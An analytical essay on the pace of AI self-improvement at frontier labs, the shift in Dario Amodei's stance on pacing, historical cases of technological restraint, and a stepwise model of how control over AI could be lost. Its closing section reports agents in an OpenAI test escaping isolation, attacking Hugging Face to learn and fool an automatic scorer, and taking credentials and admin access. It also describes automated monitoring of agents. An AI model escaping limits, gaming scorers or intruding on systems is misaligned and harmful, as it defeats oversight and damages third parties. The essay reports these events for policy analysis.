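Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed ways for the public to track the share of AI research that AI performs. News reports focused on its finding that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise, according to *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

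*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the share of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work led by Claude rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but it did not run any of the measured work entirely by itself. To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model judged how automated it was.

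Claude, Anthropic's own product, graded its own contribution, so the 26% figure is best treated as rough. The rise from under 1% in six months is harder to dismiss, if Anthropic measured both dates the same way. But leading 26% of the tasks doesn't mean making 26% of the progress, because the tasks Claude doesn't lead may include most of the decisions about what to try next.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had developed an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined work but still needs someone to define it.

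Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not rule out 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate depends on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers.

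METR also guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic without AI would have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

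Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." A sceptic would most want to see the analysis of bottlenecks, which was among the redacted material, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

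AI may be speeding up research at Anthropic without having many of the ideas. METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, and a company can go much faster if its researchers no longer have to write or debug code. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that a mild kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, with people using one generation of models to write code for the next. He thinks attempts to have models improve other models have brought minor gains and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, thinks the companies are now much closer to the big leaps, and he called full autonomy "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

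Forecasts of full self-improvement mostly extend the recent curves. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The forecast may be right, but it projects more than a year ahead from a few months of data, and the last tasks to be automated could be the hardest. Full recursive self-improvement still looks feasible enough that companies are spending heavily on the steps towards it, so the question of restraint can't be put off to a later decade, as it can with mirror bacteria.

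### Who could carry on

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. That is fewer than the number of groups that could edit embryos, and about the same as the number of nuclear powers when Kennedy was worried about nuclear proliferation.

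AI has few developers, but they are following much the same path a few months apart, so if the leader stops, the next company gets to the same point a few months later. In the earlier calculation, one of three builders could push the likely date back by more than a decade by leaving, but that assumed three slow, independent projects.

Even the models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only some months. This short lag is weaker support for "if we stop, others will" than it seems. The leading companies have stronger models that they don't release, so their real lead is probably longer. The lag also reflects how quickly followers can catch up after someone else has shown what works, which is easier than going first. If the leaders stopped, the followers might match today's models within months and then slow down, because they would have nobody to follow.

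They would also need chips. Democratic countries have a substantial lead over China in computing power, which Anthropic calls the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. Running experiments takes chips and is one of the things most likely to limit self-improvement, so a shortage hurts a follower most when it tries to take the lead.

Vinge's claim that a ban merely changes who wins is true only if the remaining rivals are about as capable as those who stop and can progress without their discoveries. If one American company stops, both conditions roughly hold, because it has several close rivals with their own chips. If all the American companies stop together, both conditions become doubtful. So a single company has a much better excuse for continuing than the United States does. If China also agreed to stop, the remaining actors would be much further behind, though falling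 costs would bring them closer every year.

### "Fundamentally untenable"

People outside the companies had already asked for more than a slowdown. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading company paused. In October 2025 the institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI, signed the statement, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

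Three months later, Amodei explained why he thought such demands were hopeless. Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), reported the publication of his 38-page essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January. The essay called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Amodei argued that the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company did not build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic countries held back, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He saw no way to convince them to stop, because the prize was so valuable and there was no means of enforcement.

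This is the someone-will-build-it argument, made by the head of one of the companies building powerful AI, and it mixes two forms of the argument. Amodei wrote that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor, or even learned to control fire. That undated claim doesn't help anyone decide what to do in 2026. The argument depends on the dated claim that rivals would be "nearly as fast".

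Amodei qualified the argument in the same essay. He thought democratic governments could set authoritarian countries back a few years by denying them chips and the machines that make them. Companies in the democracies could then use the extra time to build more carefully. He also thought much stronger action might eventually be justified if better evidence of concrete danger appeared.

By June, Anthropic was asking for a way for companies in several countries to slow or pause together and verify that the others had done so. It still held that a pause by one company would only change who leads. Amodei published an essay on policy that month, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic called for binding audits of the most advanced models.

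That changed on 12 September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack.

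He said he had not supported the pause of 2023 because he thought nobody could have used the time well. Studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how that happens. He thought even one or two extra years, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

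Neither reason addresses what he wrote in January. AI has become more dangerous and faster, but that does not by itself make an authoritarian government more willing to stop. Amodei seems to have changed his mind about how much of its lead the United States can safely give up, but not about what rivals would do with a complete halt. His three-step plan reflects this. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

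### What the companies and governments did

Several heads of AI companies publicly joined the call to slow down that weekend. President Trump, whose government was the only one able to impose restraint on most of those companies, refused to slow American development.

Eight days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted eleven days, until 1 October. It shows that a leading developer can stop for that long while its rivals carry on, but not whether OpenAI would stop if it meant losing its position as a leading developer.

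In a smaller step, the White House moved in September, the month of a state visit, to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which matters when each suspects the other of racing. It would not limit what either country builds or let either government inspect the other's data centres, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants.

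On 28 September some of the field's pioneers warned that the "window for action may close" once AI begins to improve itself (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed the next day. Amodei says it advocated industry-wide steps similar to his outside evaluators. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that signed it could abandon it without breaking the law.

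Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, measures to pace the frontier, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic announced that it would start with a 14-day wait. It would also delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

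The steps so far differ a good deal in length and in who can enforce them:

| Step | Length | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | OpenAI |
| White House accord, 29 September | no fixed end | nobody; it is voluntary |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model in research | 14 days per model | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's delay in training its next model | at least 6 weeks | Anthropic |
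| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days per model | the government, if Congress passes it |

Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He wrote that if Anthropic ever lost that belief, it would stop. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative magazine National Review, reported that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic."

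### The case for racing and the case against

The case for racing is that somebody will build powerful AI, and it matters a great deal who does it first. Anthropic made this case in a paper about two possible futures for the United States and China in 2028. It argues that democracies must lead because the leaders will shape the rules for everyone, and that they should protect their lead in computing power. A leader can also slow down at a dangerous moment, while a country that is behind has to choose between caution and catching up.

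There is also a humanitarian argument against delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, delaying it will lead to deaths that could have been prevented, and a safer machine in 2030 won't help someone who dies this year. This is a serious argument against delay for its own sake, but it is much weaker if moving too fast could cause far more deaths than the delay would.

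In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a bad choice even for a country that cares only about its own interests. Racing would leave less time for safety research and raise the risk of catastrophe. It could make nuclear conflict more likely, for example, because a country that expects its enemy to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to act first. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, so it might gain less than it expects. They prefer international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, which they think would secure most of the benefits at much lower risk.

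Much of this dispute depends on whether the winner could control the machine. If the first country to build it keeps control and gains a lasting advantage, coming second is a disaster, and racing can make sense even at considerable risk. If the winner is likely to lose control, as Borretti expects, there is no advantage to win, and each side should want the other to slow down almost as much as it wants to slow down itself. The race then looks more like the one for mirror bacteria, where a second builder gains no protection from the first. Even governments that disagree about which case is true have reason to talk if they think loss of control is likely enough.

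The weak point of cooperation is checking that everyone complies, as the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention showed. Frontier AI is easier to monitor than biological weapons in one respect, because it needs huge data centres full of chips that only a few companies can make. But it is hard to tell from outside whether those chips are running existing models for customers or training a successor.

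Amodei's version of racing depends on what he calls the "race to the top", in which a careful company that succeeds pulls its competitors towards better practices. For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which he says makes those companies more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

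Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff. Anthropic is in two races, one to safer practices and one to superintelligence, and it draws its competitors into both. If even the best practices fall far short of what superintelligence requires, as Mowshowitz believes, the second race does more harm than the first does good. By Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still move others toward safer practices, though less strongly. The last few months of Anthropic's lead are therefore harder to justify than the company's existence.

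*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the EA Forum, criticises the national version of the same reasoning. Amodei foresees dangers that include billions of autonomous armed drones and a surveillance state that nobody can escape, and the essay objects to the conclusion that his company must therefore help the United States stay ahead of China. Amodei also worries about democracies misusing these tools, and wrote in January that they could turn inward and create tyranny at home. The objection still has some force, because a race weakens the people within each country who would insist on limits.

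### Whose interests a slowdown serves

Some critics think the companies' warnings are self-serving. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening officials into writing rules that would suit it. A leading company does have something to gain from a slowdown, because audits and evaluators cost a large company relatively little and a start-up a lot, and restrictions on chips for China hold back foreign competitors. In his September essay, Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company that was behind might well read that as a plan to keep the leading companies ahead.

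Anthropic's restraint did not obviously hurt it either. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its waiting period. Investors may have thought that a 14-day wait would cost little, or that a law would cost rivals more. They may also have been reacting to something else, and one morning's trading is weak evidence of the waiting period's effect.

Other details fit the accusation less well. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A firm trying to write its own rules would normally ask for the opposite on both points. The six-week delay also applies only to Anthropic. The redactions in METR's report could support either view, because withholding research secrets both protects Anthropic's lead and avoids speeding up everyone else.

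The more basic complaint is that the companies keep building what they warn against. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, *TIME*, October 2026) covers a report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working to build self-improving AI even as they warn of its dangers. Amodei answers that his company alone can't stop the race. This is the same excuse as before, and it is a fairly good one for a single company that is a few months ahead. The excuse is weaker when all the leading companies use it at once, since together they are most of the "others" who would supposedly go ahead.

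The warnings could be true even if the people giving them are acting out of self-interest. An arms manufacturer who calls for arms control may be insincere and still be right that the weapons are dangerous.

### Whether, how fast and under what checks

Whether to slow AI is a separate question from whether anyone will build it, though people often argue about the two as if they were the same. Amodei has hardly changed his view since January on whether someone will build self-improving AI, except that he now says full recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". But he has gone from thinking a substantial slowdown untenable to demanding one. The steps that companies and governments have taken so far all concern pace or checks, and none would prevent anyone from building it.

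These limits still matter, because a speed limit has the most effect when progress is fastest. Suppose a company needs 120 days to get from one model to the next. Requiring a 14-day wait before the new model may help build the next one would stretch each round to 134 days at most. If AI cut the work to ten days, the same wait would more than double each round. However fast the work became, a company could complete no more than 26 rounds a year with a 14-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. The rule would barely slow today's progress, but it would stop the rounds from shrinking towards zero.

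A 90-day wait would also be long in a field where followers are only months behind. Amodei therefore has a reason to pair his speed limit with controls on chips. If followers can't get enough computing power to take the lead, the leaders risk little by waiting. Otherwise, each round of waiting gives followers a chance to close the gap, and American companies will press for a shorter wait.

The rule would need good definitions. A company could keep adjusting an old model and claim it never made a new one, or let the new model advise on research without calling this "improving the next model". Lorica likewise asks what counts as AI-driven self-improvement and what a meaningful independent evaluation would require.

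Machines already do much of the monitoring of Anthropic's AI agents. According to company figures reported by IT之家, the agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them. A second system flags around 100,000 records of the agents' work each week for a closer look, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. Those 50 may be the right ones to review, but people have to trust the monitors for that.

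Outside evaluators can question a company's own conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Evaluators can publish such disagreements, but only the company itself, or a law that does not yet exist, could make it wait.

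## What separates the technologies that were built from those that were not

Nobody can yet make an AI company wait, so much depends on why builders hold back when they are free to go ahead. The table compares the main cases so far and adds solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, usually with particles spread in the upper atmosphere). Many entries are rough judgements. "None yet" means that nobody can build the technology.

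| Technology | Capable actors | Cost | Visibility of the work | Gain to the builder | Profit along the way | Safer substitute | Who bears the harm | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying space probes | none yet | $3–30 billion (Tipler) | high | none in a lifetime | little | telescopes, ordinary probes | unknown | not built |
| Free-living assemblers | none yet | unknown | low | little beyond what a fixed factory gives | some | factories that stay put | everyone | not built |
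| Nuclear weapons | about 31 states | billions of dollars | high | security, status | some, from reactors | a nuclear-armed ally | enemies, perhaps everyone | ten states built them |
| Biological weapons | probably more states than for nuclear | lower than nuclear | low | small for most states | little | nuclear or conventional weapons | enemies and the builder's own people | US gave them up, Soviets expanded in secret |
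| Human cloning | many clinics | modest | low | small | some, from cloning animals | IVF, donors | surrogates, the child | no confirmed case |
| Heritable editing | many clinics | modest | low for one birth, high for a business | fame, few customers | some | embryo testing | the child and descendants | three known children |
| Mirror bacteria | none yet | about $500 million | moderate | small | yes, from mirror drugs | mirror molecules made by chemists | everyone | not built |
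| Solar geoengineering | about ten states | $1–10 billion a year | high at full scale | modest share of a huge benefit | little | emission cuts, sea walls | everyone, unevenly | tiny releases only |
| Self-copying software | tens of thousands of people or more | weeks of work | very low | money, sabotage, curiosity | yes | none for an attacker | owners of other computers | built often, contained so far |
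| Self-improving AI | four to six companies | many billions of dollars | data centres high, their use low | very large | yes, at every step | slower or narrower AI | perhaps everyone | partly built |

### Which features seem to matter

The number of actors able to build a technology explains little by itself about whether it gets built. Thousands of clinics could try to clone a person or edit an embryo, but there have been no confirmed clones and only three edited children. Far fewer states could build a nuclear bomb, and ten did. In the hazard formula, having many actors makes building nearly certain only if each has a real chance of going ahead, and an actor with nothing to gain may have almost none. When actors have something to gain, as with computer worms, their number matters a great deal.

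Cost limits who can build a technology, but it rarely stops a government that badly wants the result. North Korea paid for a nuclear bomb, yet nobody is known to have cloned a child, which would cost much less. Outsiders can interrupt visible work more easily, but that doesn't necessarily make the builder want to stop. South Africa called off its nuclear test after a satellite photographed the site, then carried on making bombs. Harm to other people hasn't deterred builders much on its own either, as the Soviet germ weapons programme shows.

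Technologies tend to get built when the builder can keep the gains. A bomb protects the state that builds it, for example, while the rewards of a self-copying probe would go to people not yet born.

Profit along the way also matters. If a machine makes money only once it is finished, somebody has to fund it with no assurance of a return, perhaps for decades. If every step towards it can be sold, each step is worth taking for its own sake, and nobody has to decide to build the dangerous version. This is the worrying entry in the row for mirror bacteria, because drug companies have reason to pay for many of the early steps.

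Safer substitutes make a riskier technology less worth building. Few couples need embryo editing when they can have their embryos tested instead, and Sweden's expectation of American protection made building its own nuclear bomb look like a poor use of money.

The claim that nobody stood to gain from a technology needs evidence other than the fact that nobody built it. For cloning there is some such evidence of gain, since companies find customers for cloned pets. Even so, ten cases are too few to separate the effects of seven features, and some other explanation might fit the table just as well.

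### Three temptations that people resisted

AI Impacts thinks someone will very likely create superhuman AI "at some point", but it has also looked for counterexamples. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists cases in which somebody seemed to have a large incentive to pursue a technology and did not. The group calls a case a "resisted technological temptation" only if the reason was concern about harm that would not soon fall on the decision-maker, such as risks to distant people. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three such cases.

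No country has carried out geoengineering by injecting particles into the stratosphere, though its estimated benefit far exceeds its direct cost. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger put the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

Nuclear power was partly restrained. Many countries built plants, but Italy banned them, and American safety rules made them about ten times as expensive to build. Heninger estimates that countries that blocked nuclear power have lost $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year because they ran dirtier plants instead.

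In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines on the basis of ordinary trials. AI Impacts puts the deaths from the delay at many thousands in one passage and at 100,000 to a million in another, so its figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

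AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws some lessons, several of which it calls speculative. Social norms were powerful, especially when backed by an enforceable rule. If Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of regulators, for example, it would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived as a company. Regulators also have an incentive to refuse approval, because people blame them for approving something harmful but hardly ever for blocking something good. But norms are mostly local, and France built nuclear reactors while Italy refused them.

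Scientists had unusual influence early on, and their norms spread across countries. Until 2006 climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo, and journals published one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, broke the taboo, and by 2009 the number had risen to more than fifty. When a field is small, a few respected scientists can keep others from working on it, but one of them can also end that restraint.

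Blocking the use of a technology also slowed its development. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by a constant fraction. When construction slowed, builders gained experience more slowly, and the plants stayed expensive. The problem is worse for geoengineering. Large countries won't use it without outdoor experiments, but opponents block those experiments partly because nobody has shown that it is safe, which would itself take experiments.

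AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is that the value was hard for any one actor to capture. Pfizer would have sold about as much vaccine two months later. For geoengineering, Heninger went through the possible builders one by one:

- A large country would gain something like $10 billion a year on balance, which is at most a hundredth of the benefit to the world.
- A coastal city could protect itself with levees for the same money or less.
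- An oil company might just about break even, and customers and governments might punish it.

Geoengineering would save the United States or China $10 billion a year, which is a small gain compared with being blamed for every failed monsoon. No single actor stood to gain the trillions in the headline figure. Geoengineering is therefore weaker evidence that countries resist temptation than it first appears, though it is still some evidence when a country could save itself $10 billion a year and doesn't.

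### Geoengineering since those studies

For a while, opponents continued to stop experiments in solar radiation modification. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* describes a Harvard experiment that would have released chalk particles from a high balloon to see how they spread. Indigenous and environmental groups stopped a test flight over Sweden, and Harvard gave up the project in 2024. That May, the city council of Alameda, California, halted a test that sprayed salt water to brighten clouds, after learning about it from *The New York Times*.

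Private companies have been harder to discourage. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, sells "cooling credits" and launches balloons of sulphur dioxide. It began in Mexico in 2022, moved to the United States when the Mexican government announced a ban, and in 2025 told American regulators that it had released about a tenth of a ton in all. A serious attempt to cool the planet would take millions of tons. The company had only thirteen months of cash left in December 2026, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

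Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, is better funded. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that it has raised $75 million and designed tiny silica particles to spray from about eleven miles up. In a 2023 pitch to investors, the company projected full deployment as early as 2035 and revenue of around $1.5 billion a year. Stardust says the pitch no longer reflects its thinking. According to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026), it now describes its work as research and development and wants governments as customers. It may already have experimented outdoors, but SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* lists the dates, place and type of any test as undisclosed.

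Could a company simply go ahead? Reynolds and Wagner (2019), in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, thought that large numbers of private people might do the job between them, and that states could find them very hard to control. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, considered a programme that cools the Earth by 1°C by mid-century. It would need a hundred or more specialised aircraft, which only ten states could manage, and only the United States and China could do it over strong opposition. A more recent Harvard study also found that rogue actors were unlikely to take over, according to the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026)

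Make Sunsets' record supports the Harvard view. Anyone can start geoengineering, but it would take ten million companies releasing a tenth of a ton each to reach one million tons. Unlike a self-copying machine, a small geoengineering project does not grow by itself.

Formal rules have had little to do with the outcome. Delegates to the UN Environment Assembly have proposed two resolutions on geoengineering and adopted neither (Lazard, *Planetary Power*, 2026). American state legislators introduced 70 bills against geoengineering or weather modification in their last session, and one passed (Federation of American Scientists, *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*). Florida, one of three states with a ban, credits it with stopping such activity, although none was taking place there.

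Meanwhile, the taboo on solar geoengineering is weakening. More than 250 people attended a three-day summit in Reykjavik in October, according to *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (Heatmap News, 2026). Britain is spending £57 million on research that includes some small outdoor experiments. Policymakers in the United States and Europe are privately considering the technology, two former officials said in *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026). *Weather sovereignty* (Kelkar, 2026) describes arguments in American policy circles that Washington can't leave this capability to its strategic rivals.

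If the factors in the table are the ones that matter, these last changes deserve the most attention. A government that pays Stardust turns a benefit spread across the world into income for one company, and a government that fears a Chinese programme has a reason to build that is unrelated to the climate. Both may hold back for some time because the effects are poorly understood. Models consistently show that particles could start cooling the planet within months, but they give conflicting results on whether some regions would get more rain or less. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) points out that six decades after the first papers, nobody can say whether the method could ever be used responsibly.

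### Why history undercounts restraint, and overcounts it

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, compiled a much longer list in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). It includes radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, American weather control in Vietnam, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

In 1963 the United States' Project West Ford put hundreds of millions of short copper needles into orbit, so that military radio signals could bounce off them if an enemy cut the undersea cables. Astronomers protested. Communications satellites soon did the job better, and the United States launched no more needles.

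Another is OGAS, a national computer network that the Soviet scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed in the 1960s for running the planned economy. Ministries fought over who would control it, and in 1970 the leadership declined to fund the full plan.

Maas argues that we undercount weapons that somebody considered and dropped, because they are easier to forget than new weapons and get a footnote at most. People also tend to misread why a project was dropped, assuming that it could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

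Maas's own list may have the opposite bias, counting projects as restraint when they ended for other reasons. Fear of harm was not the main reason that either the needles or the Soviet network ended. Maas counts Excalibur, an American plan for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, among projects that the United States gave up over risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts, which hasn't investigated Excalibur, leaves it off its list of resisted temptations and groups it with other failures to pursue a gain. Physicists disputed Excalibur's test results, so doubts that it would work may have been enough to end it. Some entries were only delayed. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, but the sawmills were eventually built.

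A researcher who corrects only for false restraint can end up further from the truth than one who corrects for neither bias, as some invented numbers show. Suppose people seriously considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 50 and dropped 50, and 25 of the dropped ones were unpromising. The true rate of restraint is then 25 out of the 75 worth building, or a third. If historians hear of 90% of the built technologies but only 20% of the dropped ones, they find 45 and 10, and the apparent rate of restraint is 10 out of 55, or 18%. If they then discard the five unpromising cases, the rate falls to 5 out of 50, or 10%.

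### How to tell restraint from lack of interest

A dropped project is good evidence of restraint if it passes four checks:

- Somebody was able to build the thing at the time.
- That actor expected to gain, and evidence from before the decision shows it, such as money already spent or a similar actor who went ahead.
- The gain was still there when the actor stopped.
- Work picked up again, or would-be builders pressed to begin, when the obstacle weakened.

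The last check, which Florida's ban would fail, is the most useful because it shows whether a rule restrains people or only bans something nobody wanted to do.

Probes, assemblers and mirror bacteria fail the first check because nobody could build them. Lack of interest seems to be the main reason human cloning was not pursued. It also seems to explain why the United States gave up germ weapons, since officials had concluded that the country was better off without them. South Africa fails the third check because it dismantled its nuclear bombs after the threat had faded.

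The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA passes every check, though biologists went back to work within months. Nuclear power in Italy passes the checks on ability and gain, judging by neighbouring France. Challenge trials pass both checks for society as a whole, but less clearly for the drug companies. South Korea and Taiwan still felt threatened when American pressure ended their nuclear weapons programmes. AI Impacts would leave them out because they stopped to avoid harm to themselves from that pressure, but anyone trying to prevent a machine from being built will care less about why they stopped than about whether such pressure could work again.

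Sweden is a mixed case, because the reward shrank while its politicians hesitated. Embryo editing is also mixed, although start-ups are now looking for a way around the American ban, which suggests that the ban does restrain some companies. Geoengineering is mixed too, because any one country would gain only modestly and there is real doubt about whether it would work safely.

In nearly all the clear cases, someone other than the builder had the power to block the technology, whether a regulator, an ethics board, a parliament or an ally. The exception is the short pause of 1974, which scientists imposed on themselves.

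### Where software and self-improving AI fit

Self-copying software has almost every feature in the table that favours building, and no outsider can block it. For now, only the hardware that AI agents need limits who can build it.

Few organizations are building self-improving AI, but the gain to each is enormous and they can keep much of it. AI Impacts expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, citing Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. Each step toward self-improving AI is also profitable. A model that speeds up a company's programmers is worth having this year, even if it never leads to full self-improvement. With several rivals a few months apart, a company that skips a step loses customers and falls behind. Maas found that past restraint was easier when a project was long and uncertain with nothing to sell along the way, when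 one institution was in charge, or when the public was hostile. He judged all three conditions to be weak or missing for AI.

The small number of chip makers and the size of the data centres do give governments a place to intervene, much as enrichment plants did for nuclear weapons. But those features restrain no one until a government acts on them, and inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were being used for.

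AI is most unusual in that its own developers fear it. People who built bombs and computer worms mostly expected the harm to fall on others, while the heads of AI companies say AI could harm everyone, including themselves. The closest parallel is the biologists who turned against mirror bacteria, but they gave up a distant project with little money in it, before many people had built careers on it. AI researchers would be giving up much more, and AI Impacts doubts that a taboo like the one that held back geoengineering can take hold in a field already so large.

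## From "someone will build it" to "control will be lost"

Even if somebody is certain to build self-improving AI, people won't necessarily lose control of it. Anyone who predicts that they will has to defend four claims:

1. Somebody builds a self-improving or self-replicating machine.
2. At least one of these machines acts against its makers' wishes.
3. People can't correct or contain it.
4. They can't undo the damage.

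The someone-will-build-it argument supports only the first claim. Rivalry gives companies and states a reason to build, but none of them gains from a machine that disobeys. The second claim needs evidence about how such machines behave, and the last two need evidence about the people trying to stop them.

Some earlier cases got further down this list than others. The Morris worm escaped its maker's control, but administrators eventually removed it. The rabbits that Thomas Austin released in Australia reached the end of the list, since nobody has managed to get rid of them.

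Some made-up numbers show how much each step matters. Suppose there is a 95% chance that somebody builds a machine capable of great harm, a 30% chance that, if so, one of these machines acts seriously against its makers' wishes, and a 30% chance that, if that happens, people fail to contain it before the damage is permanent. The last figure covers the last two steps together. The chance of the whole chain is then 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 9%.

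Making the first step certain would raise the total by less than half a percentage point, while doubling either of the other figures would double it. The forecast matters more to somebody who starts out doubting it, since going from a 20% chance of building to 95% raises the total from about 2% to 9%.

Anyone estimating the probability of a step has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. A machine that has deceived its makers is probably harder to contain than an average one, so estimating each probability separately and multiplying them will give too low an answer.

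### What happened in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers. It had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet, but they got around both limits. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it; METR found no grand ambition behind the attack.

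Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agents got into some of the company's internal datasets and obtained several credentials. The company found no sign that the agents had altered its public models. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

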